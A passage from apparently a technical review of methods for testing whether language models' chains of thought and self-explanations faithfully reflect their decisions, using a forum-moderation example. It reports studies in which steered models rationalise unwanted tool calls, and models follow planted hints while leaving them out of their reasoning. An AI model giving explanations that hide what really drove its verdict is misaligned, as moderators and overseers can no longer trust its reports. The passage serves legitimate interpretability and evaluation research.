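Removing the chain changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on sports, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the models usually have their answer before they reason.

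The figures for logical deduction are puzzling, however. Qwen 2.5 3B was right on 83.2% of these questions with reasoning and 72.4% without. Without reasoning, it must therefore have missed at least 13% of the questions it got right with reasoning, since (83.2 − 72.4) / 83.2 is 0.13. Yet none of its 50 answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. If the true rate were 13%, this would happen about once in a thousand tries.

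The two no-chain conditions used different prompts, which probably explains the gap. For the accuracy test, Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from the four worked examples in the prompt and told the model to give only the answer. For the dots, they left the reasoning in the examples, so the model could learn from them how to approach the problem even though it wrote no reasoning of its own. Whether the chain looks necessary can therefore depend on which prompt is used.

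A researcher can also remove only part of the chain, which Lanham and colleagues called early answering. The researcher keeps the first few steps, asks for the verdict at once, and repeats this with more steps until the chain is complete. If the verdict is the same from the first step onward, the later steps didn't change it. If it changes after the fourth step, that step is worth examining. As with full removal, the model may react to the odd format, because it rarely sees an argument that breaks off in the middle followed by a request for a verdict.

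### Inserting an error

Inserting an error into the written reasoning tests whether the model follows it. In the anachronism task, removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of the answers, while misleading reasoning changed more than half for every model. The models didn't need the reasoning to answer, but they gave up correct answers when it supported wrong ones.

This shows that a chain can control the verdict, but not that the model's own chain did. Conversely, a model that ignores an inserted error may have good grounds for its original answer. Cox and colleagues note that returning to the correct answer is arguably what a user would want, although it means that the written reasoning doesn't explain the verdict.

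Corruption tests have a more basic problem when the chain states its own conclusion. Solutions in mathematics benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5 3B such solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time. Errors in the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy. Errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%, but only from 96% to 92% when Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning. Without the second result, the first would suggest that the decisive computation happens at the end.

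Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, using 300 problems for each combination. When both were correct, the model was right every time. It was still right on 95% of the problems when only the reasoning was corrupted, but on only 40% when only the answer line was wrong. The model answered just 6% correctly from the question alone, so it was clearly using the supplied text, mostly the answer line at the end.

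The effect weakens in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 1% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the wording, because the wrong ending was more forceful for the 7B model than for the two larger models.

A model that copies its answer from the last line may still have computed that answer in earlier steps. Garcia's main tests give the model a finished solution, so they show how it reads a chain of reasoning rather than how it generates one. In separate probes during generation, the model had fixed its answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Written steps can also strongly affect accuracy when there is no answer to copy. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions never restated the result, corrupting the first third of the solution lowered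 the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%.

A moderation chain that ends "so this is a personal attack" also states its verdict. Inserting an error in that sentence only tests whether the model copies the stated verdict, so the sentence should be removed before the test begins. Cox and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop each chain before any statement of the answer and not to add one, so simple copying can't account for the changes in the table.

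Garcia recommends three controls for such studies: measuring accuracy on the question alone, recording where the chain states its answer, and corrupting every position instead of one. The text that replaces a deleted line also needs checking. Garcia's first placeholder, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of its 100 answers. A second, neutral placeholder avoided most of this.

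### Reading the score after each step

All the tests so far count changed verdicts, and a verdict changes only when the score crosses 0.5. The score itself can reveal much smaller effects. One can read it after each step, as Chegini and colleagues did after each token.

Suppose the parking comment scores 0.60 with no chain of reasoning. The score is 0.62 after the model restates the rule, 0.93 after it notes that the comment calls some drivers idiots, 0.30 after it observes that nobody in the discussion admits to having parked there, and 0.08 at the end of the chain. In log-odds these are 0.4, 0.5, 2.6, −0.8 and −2.4. The observation about the discussion lowered the log-odds by 3.4, a larger change than any other step produced. In a second run, one can delete only that sentence and check whether the score stays high.

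The harmless video-script request that Chegini and colleagues traced is a real case of this kind. The written concern about scams evidently caused the false alarm. A different chain of reasoning might not have mentioned scams, so the curve explains only this run, not the model's general behaviour.

Deleting a sentence leaves a gap, which can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the content. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, avoids the gap by leaving the text in place and blocking the model's attention to one statement at a time. Dalton measures a statement's importance by how much blocking it shifts the model's predictions for the final answer or for the most affected later step. The method was applied to addition problems using Olmo-3 7B, whose developers published versions from three successive stages of training.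 The statements of interest were about carries (the 1 that moves to the next column when two digits add up to ten or more).

Statements that applied a carry had more influence in the two later versions than in the first. Statements that repeated the problem had little influence in any version. The middle version was about as sensitive to carries as the last one but didn't gain comparable accuracy from it, so a step can influence what follows without making the answer better.

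### Finding the answer before the chain begins

If a model has its answer before it reasons, the answer should be somewhere in its activations at that point. Cox and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each layer, they averaged the activations at the colon over 500 training examples, separately for those that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, and they scored each new example by how closely its activations pointed in that direction.

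With the best layer for each model and task, this score predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for nearly every model on anachronisms and social acceptability, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

A high AUROC shows that the answer is predictable at the colon, but the model may not have reached that answer yet. For example, an iPhone at Iwo Jima makes "yes, this is an anachronism" predictable once the model has registered the iPhone, even if it still has to work out what follows. Cox and colleagues accept something like this, and suggest that the direction represents a general concept that happens to determine the answer, such as "impossible", rather than the answer itself.

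To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations at every token while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. They pushed towards "no" where the model had correctly answered "yes", and vice versa. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers in every combination. In the smaller models, random pushes also changed up to about half of the answers, as would be expected if they reduced the model to guessing. Random pushes had little effect on the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the results for those models are more convincing.

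Cox and colleagues expected two kinds of faulty reasoning from a model steered into a wrong answer, and found both. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its verdict that a sentence about him was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

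A third kind, incoherent chains, had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and it was more common than either of the others. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as incoherent, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailment. It labeled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since every answer was wrong. The share of incoherent chains rose with steering strength, so one effect of steering is to damage the model's reasoning.

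The two expected kinds also support different conclusions. In a confabulation, the altered text implies the altered answer, so the answer may come from the text, just as it would if the written reasoning produced the verdict. Only non-entailment shows the answer changing against the written argument. Even that doesn't prove that the model committed to its answer early, because the push also applied to the tokens where the model wrote its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stopping the push before the final sentence would help settle it.

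### Decisions to use a tool

All five models in that study were ordinary chat models. Reasoning models get additional training in which their chains help them earn rewards, which might make them rely on the chains more. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe worked well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, reached a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the yes/no decision a model makes, after reasoning, about whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, in response to a user's request. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The predictions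 got worse early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the decisions may have changed in between.

Some of this predictability could come from the prompt. If no suitable tool is available for a request, the decision is easy to predict whether or not the model uses its chain of thought.

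Steering again changed behaviour. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, it flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. In one example, the user asked to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally declined. When steered, it wrote that the tool didn't play music but still set the volume to 100.

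Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. Both judges agreed on 58 chains in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on the main benchmark. They found invented facts or intentions in 53 of these, and in the other five the model mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. A moderator reading one of these chains would get no hint of the real cause.

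One of their results suggests that the written reasoning does affect the decision, though they don't develop it. Steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call flipped 62% of its decisions on the main benchmark when it reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, it shouldn't make the decision easier to change. Perhaps the effect of steering builds up over the chain, as each slanted sentence makes the next more likely. The reasoning would then be part of what caused the tool call, as well as a misleading account of why the model made it.

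### A decodable answer need not be a decision

Probes that read activations partway through a chain of reasoning can also mislead. When the reasoning covers several candidate answers, the model writes their names, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever produces that name. A probe may detect this and appear to have found the final answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by choosing moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate. They used artificial puzzles with several possible answers, all of which Qwen3.5-4B went on to solve. At the token before the wrong name, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. A probe of the same design, trained to find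 the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

They also report a contrary result on general-knowledge questions from MMLU. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length, its final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the next option it would mention. The final answer could be read at well above the baseline even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The model, task, type of probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzles, and an attempt to vary them one at a time failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. So imminent words dominate the activations in some settings but not others, and nobody has identified why.

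The researchers' steering experiment was also inconclusive. To check the method, they pushed the model towards another answer at the point where it wrote its answer, but none of 400 answers changed, so they drew no causal conclusion. In a more drastic exploratory test, they copied the entire activation at one layer from a point before one candidate's name to a point before another's. The model then wrote the copied candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

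This criticism applies most directly to readings taken inside the chain of reasoning, such as Na's. A safety classifier may give a high reading only because it is about to write "this request is harmful". The criticism applies much less to Cox and colleagues or Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes read the activations before any reasoning, when the model isn't normally about to name an answer. Their results still need a separate caution, because being able to predict the answer at that point doesn't necessarily mean the model has settled on it.

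### Which tasks need the written reasoning

The probes, removal tests and accuracy figures agree best on social acceptability. Probes could detect the answer before the chain began, replacing the chain with dots changed at most 2% of answers, and reasoning hardly affected accuracy. Applying a rule against personal attacks requires a similar judgement, since the evidence is usually a word or phrase that the model can recognise at once. In clear cases, the chain probably justifies a verdict the model would have given anyway. The hundreds of changed verdicts in the study by Chegini and colleagues suggest that this doesn't extend to borderline cases.

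Written reasoning contributes more to the verdict when each step depends on the result of the last. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Han and colleagues saw a similar rise on harder problems of the same type, from 58% to 85% for Qwen3.5-4B. On their artificial puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B was at chance when it answered directly and right 51% of the time when it reasoned. If a model can't give an answer when asked directly, it probably hadn't settled on that answer before reasoning.

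Work on arithmetic shows that finding an intermediate result inside a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. Dalton could read the carries from Olmo-3's activations with similar accuracy in the first and last versions of the model. But changing those activations didn't reliably change the sum in the way a different carry would, and in one set of 64 trials it never did. The written chains mattered more, since those from the last version led to more correct answers than those from the other two, whichever version read them. Some of that advantage may come from the copying that Garcia describes, if the chains had already stated the sum.

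Moderation rules can also require several steps. A forum might allow an insult inside a quotation, unless the user has already had a warning for quoting abuse. A model has to establish who wrote the words and whether the user has had such a warning, then combine the answers. An operator can test whether the reasoning affects the verdict by comparing the direct verdict on each input with the verdicts from several reasoning chains. Where they differ consistently, the reasoning is worth a moderator reading, because it probably contains the step that changed the verdict. A system that already averages the direct and reasoned scores has half of the data for this comparison in its logs.

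## Testing an explanation by changing the input

An explanation that a model writes after its verdict can't have affected that verdict, so editing the explanation can't show whether it is faithful. Researchers instead add something to the input or remove something from it, check whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the model's new explanation mentions what they added or removed.

Suppose the forum's software adds the line "Posted by a verified member" above the parking comment, and the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no". The model's generated explanation is that the comment criticises a way of parking and attacks nobody in particular. The added line caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt was different, but it does not appear in the explanation. The same test works on a chain of thought, which may also omit what changed the answer.

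This inference requires a stable model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that removing a comma can change a prediction. Their paper is an opinion piece without new experiments, but guarding against this instability takes little work. One can run the unedited input several times, try a few edits that shouldn't matter, such as an extra space, and then count only the edits that change the score by more than it varied in those runs.

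### Hints that models follow but don't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that cues in the prompt could steer a model's answers while its chains of thought gave other reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that reasoning models also often fail to mention hints that clearly influenced their answers.

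In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the effect with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question first without a hint, then again after a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option that the model hadn't picked. In other versions, the hint was metadata or a row of black squares marking the suggested option. Whenever the model switched to the suggested answer, another language model judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

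In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of these chains did not mention the hint. Almost none mentioned the metadata or black-square hints. The judging model's labels matched the researchers' only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

One of the three datasets, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions. With only two possible answers, any change of verdict looks as if the model followed the hint, even if the added text merely disturbed it. A useful control for yes/no classifiers is to add a line of similar length that doesn't suggest an answer and count how many verdicts change.

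A reasoning model's final answer may omit a hint that its chain of thought mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93.0% of its chains and 0.0% of its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned them in 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures come from a keyword search, so they only roughly indicate the size of the gap. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared in the chain alone in 55.4% of cases, and hardly ever in the answer alone. A moderator who sees only the final explanation can therefore miss an influence that the chain would have revealed.

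Deciding what counts as a mention is also hard. *Lie to Me* compared two automated classifiers, which rated 69.7% and 82.6% of cases faithful. Their ratings differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appeal to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

### Whether a missing hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava don't accept that all these chains are unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread over the whole network into a few sentences, so it has to leave some factors out. In their view, a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without saying anything false about the computation.

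They took chains that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots, much as Cox and colleagues did. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares, so those chains had evidently affected the answer. This is evidence of causal faithfulness, but the complaint about missing hints concerns explanatory faithfulness, which a chain lacks if it passes the professor's influence on to the answer without showing it to the reader.

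Their other experiment addresses the complaint more directly. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability was close to 0.9 at *k* = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra samples hardly helped with metadata or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is incompleteness, since the model does mention the hint when sampled enough times.

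The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring for a moderator, who reads only one explanation. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the explanation false. But a moderator who needs to know about the "verified member" line still doesn't learn about it, whether the omission comes from compression or from something worse.

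### Counting changed verdicts

Hints test only the influences that researchers think to plant. The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Among the insertions that change the verdict, it measures how often the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of the man sweeping, also includes an explanation that passes this test. A teacher in a museum asks her students to be quiet, and the model has to decide whether it follows that she wants the class to enjoy the field trip. The model first assigned all its probability to "neutral". When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", it assigned 97.2% to "contradiction" and explained that telling students to be quiet contradicts exultant enjoyment.

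A model could get a perfect result on this test by repeating the entire input in every explanation. Its explanations would never omit a word that affected the verdict, but a reader couldn't tell which words those were. A better test must therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference.

The test also ignores how much the probabilities change. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) notes that the test counts an edit if it raises a class's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it raises it from 1% to 49%.

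### Measuring the size of the shift

They address both faults with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). For each edit, the test records whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0) and how far the class probabilities shifted. The shift is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in the verdict score. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40, even though the label stays "yes".

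The CCT is the correlation between mentions and shifts. If *m* is the share of edits that the explanations mention, it equals

CCT = √(*m*(1 − *m*)) × (mean shift when mentioned − mean shift when not mentioned) / standard deviation of all shifts

The CCT ranges from −1 to 1, and is 0 if a word's effect is unrelated to whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a comment scores 0.95, and four separate insertions lower the score to 0.55, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.93. The explanations mention only the first two inserted words. The mean shift is 0.25 for these two and 0.05 for the others, the standard deviation of all four shifts is 0.147, and *m* is 0.5, so the CCT is 0.68. The original test can't use any of these insertions, because all four verdicts are still "yes".

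The two tests can rank tasks very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it gave its answer before its explanation:

| Task | Verdict-changing words mentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 70.7% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions with five options (ECQA) | 75.9% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense (ComVE) | 30.0% | 0.172 |

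On the commonsense questions, the model's explanations were long and repeated much of the input, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. The original test rated these explanations the best of any task, but the CCT shows that whether an explanation mentioned a word gave almost no information about whether the word had influenced the model.

### An example with 100 edits

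Many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities that the CCT needs. So in 2025, Siegel and colleagues proposed the phi-CCT, which records only whether the verdict changed. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables.

Suppose a forum makes 100 edits to its comments and gets these results:

| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
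|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Verdict stays the same | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The phi coefficient multiplies the two cells where mention and effect agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

phi = (12 × 56 − 8 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 36 × 64) = 480 / 1,920 = 0.25

The explanations mentioned 12 of the 20 influential edits, or 60%, and 30% of the edits that changed nothing. The original counterfactual test would use only the first percentage, while the phi-CCT uses both.

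A forum can calculate this from its system verdict. If the threshold is 0.9, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 changes the verdict.

### The effect of longer explanations

Now suppose the forum asks for shorter explanations, and these mention only 6 of the 20 influential edits and 4 of the 80 others. Phi improves to 400 / 1,200, or 0.33, even though the explanations now omit 14 of the 20 edits that changed the verdict, up from 8.

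A model can score higher on the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) by giving shorter explanations. Edits that don't change the verdict are far more common than edits that do, so mentioning them lowers the correlation more than omitting the influential ones does. Siegel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when they asked it to be concise. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of the edits changed the verdict.

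The share of edits that are influential also affects phi, even when the explanations mention each kind of edit at the same rate. If explanations mention 60% of the influential edits and 30% of the others, phi is 0.30 when half of the edits change the verdict, 0.25 when a fifth do, and 0.08 when 1.4% do. A forum that compares two classifiers this way might therefore rate one as more "faithful" only because random words change its verdicts more often.

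Siegel and colleagues treat the explanation as a classifier that predicts which edits mattered. Its recall is the share of influential edits it mentions, and its false positive rate is the share of the other edits it mentions. Neither depends on how common influential edits are. The researchers asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting in between that gave no instruction about detail. They then plotted recall against the false positive rate for each level. The F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, and a value of 0.5 means that an edit being mentioned gives no information about whether it mattered.

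One of the forum's two styles of explanation has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and the other has a recall of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Together they give an F-AUROC of 0.68. This score describes the model across its range of styles, so an operator who deploys only one style should also report that style's recall and false positive rate.

### Results from 75 models

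Siegel and colleagues tested 41 instruction-tuned and 34 pretrained models from 13 families. Most of the open models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The set also included seven commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accessed through their interfaces. The researchers tested each model on 20,000 edits per dataset. Several edits came from the same original text, so treating them as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were. The researchers therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling the original texts rather than the individual edits.

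Within each model family, larger models got higher F-AUROC scores. All the metrics also rose with accuracy on the underlying task. Instruction tuning did not consistently raise the scores. Pretrained models imitated the length of the human explanations in their prompts, and much of the difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models came from how many words each tended to mention.

The token probabilities added little to the averages. Across models, datasets and prompts, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%. The phi-CCT figure was 94% for the pretrained models alone, so the cause is probably not that instruction tuning saturated the scores and left few partial shifts to measure. More likely, random words seldom cause partial shifts because most have almost no effect.

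This suggests that an operator without token probabilities can still compare classifiers fairly well. I would reserve the probabilities for deliberate edits, such as replacing "idiot" with a milder word, because those may well move a score from 0.95 to 0.55. Siegel and colleagues also recommend checking the probabilities in individual cases to see whether a verdict was borderline.

The improvement with scale doesn't necessarily mean that larger models report their decisions more accurately. Siegel and colleagues point out that their tasks have natural solutions, so a competent model probably reaches the answer much as a person would. A model trained to give explanations that people find convincing would then describe its real reasons by coincidence. They suggest testing this with ambiguous tasks that have several plausible routes to an answer, and with edits that affect only some of those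 routes. For a forum, the equivalent is a case where the convincing reason may differ from the real one, such as the "verified member" line.

### What single-word edits miss

Random insertions often make strange sentences. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate the edited texts for naturalness and kept the top 5%, after finding that even the top 20% contained many highly unnatural ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that unnatural text can cause behaviour unrelated to the original decision, such as a refusal. They add that text written by another model may contain patterns that affect the tested model's response. An operator can partly avoid these problems by having moderators write the edits and checking that the results look like real comments.

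Redundancy is a harder problem. Suppose a comment reads "Only an idiot or a moron would park there" and scores 0.98. Removing either insult alone lowers the score to 0.96, but removing both lowers it to 0.05. Someone who tests one word at a time would conclude that neither insult matters and mark down an explanation that mentions them. Inserting words has the same weakness, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because a new reason for a verdict has little effect if the text already contains a sufficient one.

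The check for mentions is also crude. The researchers looked for the inserted word or another form of it, so they missed synonyms. An explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. The researchers tried using language models to judge the mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other kinds of errors.

### Explanations that name the important words

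Some self-explanations consist of a list of the words that supposedly decided the verdict. These are easy to test by deletion. Two measures compare the model's score for its original verdict before and after:

- comprehensiveness = score on the full text − score without the named words
- sufficiency = score on the full text − score on the named words alone

A good list has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the parking comment scores 0.73 in full, 0.10 without "idiot" and 0.70 when cut down to "idiot" alone, a list containing only that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.63 and a sufficiency of 0.03.

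*Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?* (Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 300 Persian texts. Four models assigned each text one of six emotions and named the five most influential words. The researchers then replaced those words with a placeholder, or kept only those words, and asked for the emotion again. They calibrated the token probabilities with temperature scaling, using 210 other texts. The table shows the results when the models classified each text before naming the words.

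| Model | Comprehensiveness before calibration | Comprehensiveness after calibration | Verdicts changed without the words | Verdicts changed with only the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.27 | 38% | 22% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.18 | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.08 | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 40% | 29% |

After calibration, GPT-4 Turbo fell from the highest comprehensiveness to the third highest, although its explanations and verdicts were the same. It fell only because calibration compressed its scores more than GPT-4o's. Comparing comprehensiveness between models therefore partly measures how overconfident their scores are. The share of changed verdicts doesn't have this problem, because temperature scaling doesn't change the labels.

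For three of the four models, removing the five words left at least 60% of the verdicts unchanged. The words may not have mattered, or the rest of the text may have conveyed the same emotion. Herrewijnen and colleagues also mention that models sometimes keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed, apparently by relying on prior knowledge. Removing five random words would provide a useful comparison, but Mehrazar and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when this is done. In short texts, the number could be considerable.

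The models' lists agreed more with each other than with those of 25 Persian speakers. This comparison helps assess plausibility, but a model could rely on quite different words from a person and still name them faithfully.

### Comparison with attribution methods

Other methods find influential words without prompting the model for an explanation. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the score. LIME removes many random combinations of words and fits a linear regression to the resulting scores, so that each word's coefficient estimates its influence. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, which requires access to the model's weights.

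Mehrazar and colleagues describe two earlier studies that compared models' lists of words with attribution methods. Huang and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's lists with LIME and occlusion, but measured the effects with the model's stated confidence. Randl and colleagues (2025) used models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared their lists mainly with gradient methods. Mehrazar and colleagues improved on Huang and colleagues' comparison by using token probabilities, but they didn't run an attribution method themselves.

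Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing each word, while a model's list is a claim that may be false. Occlusion can still miss the two redundant insults, which LIME may detect because it sometimes removes both. The model's list takes one extra call, occlusion takes one call per word, and LIME usually takes many more. When a user appeals the verdict on a seven-word comment, occlusion takes only seven calls, so the forum has no reason to rely on the model's list alone.

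### Asking for the explanation can change the verdict

All these tests assume that the model would have given the same verdict without being asked to explain it. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this, because the request for an explanation may influence the decision. The experiments above support their concern. All four models in the Persian study were 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate when they named the words before classifying the text. In the 2024 study by Siegel and colleagues, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 85.5% when it answered first to 74.9% when it explained first.

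If a prompt asks for a verdict and an explanation together, the request for an explanation can affect the verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the model has already read the request. It is safer to get the verdict with the deployed prompt and then ask for the explanation in a separate message, as Mehrazar and colleagues did when the model classified first. If the deployed prompt asks for both, the test should keep that wording. Running the same inputs without the request for an explanation will show how much the request changes the score.

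### Labels that sway model judges

Language models can also judge which of two texts is better and explain their choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect such judges. For each of 1,000 comparisons, one model wrote two summaries of the same document, with the same content in different words. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose the better summary. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

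The researchers left the summaries unchanged and varied the labels. They showed no labels, labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction method, the same labels swapped, or credible-looking badges that meant nothing. With a plain prompt, the judges never declared a tie. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
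|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but it isn't clear what the judges responded to. If they preferred the summary labelled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2. But every judge still chose summary 1 at least 75% of the time. This is described as very little movement towards the misleading label in the paper's main text, but as strong anchoring in the appendix. The presence of any label may have mattered more than its content.

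Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not stop the labels from influencing their choices. Gemma declared 840 ties without labels, but with labels it chose summary 1 in 680 cases and summary 2 in 105. This prompt also made the judges more susceptible to redundant text or a more confident tone in one of the summaries.

A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and gave its verdict last. With labels, Gemma declared 925 ties and split the remaining choices 39 to 36. It resisted the labels mostly by declaring ties, which was the right answer for these pairs. These pairs don't show whether the procedure also resists labels when one summary is slightly better.

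The evidence about the judges' explanations is weaker than the evidence about their verdicts. For cases where the label left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), and they report values of 0.75 to 0.81. By their formula, the numerical representations of the two explanations would need an average cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, so a clearly negative average is hard to believe for short texts defending the same choice. With the padded summaries, the explanations changed by only 0.08 to 0.28 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

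They also measured how often the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. The share was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and at most 10% for the other three judges. The study doesn't give the same figure for explanations written when the judge saw no labels, so we can't tell whether the labels raised it. It also has no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The study shows that labels can change a judge's verdict on unchanged text, but not how often the judge then invents a reason for that verdict.

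## Testing whether an explanation predicts or supports the verdict

A moderator who reads the model's explanation for removing the parking comment may also want to predict how the model will classify the next one. If the explanation is that "idiot" insults other drivers, she would expect the model to keep "Only a newcomer would park there". Some tests measure how often such predictions are correct. Others treat the explanation as an argument and check whether it gives the model more reason for its verdict.

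### Predicting verdicts on related inputs

In a simulation test, a predictor, usually another language model, sees an input, the tested model's verdict on it, and a second, slightly different input. It guesses the verdict on the second input once without the model's explanation of the first verdict and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement with the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

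NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

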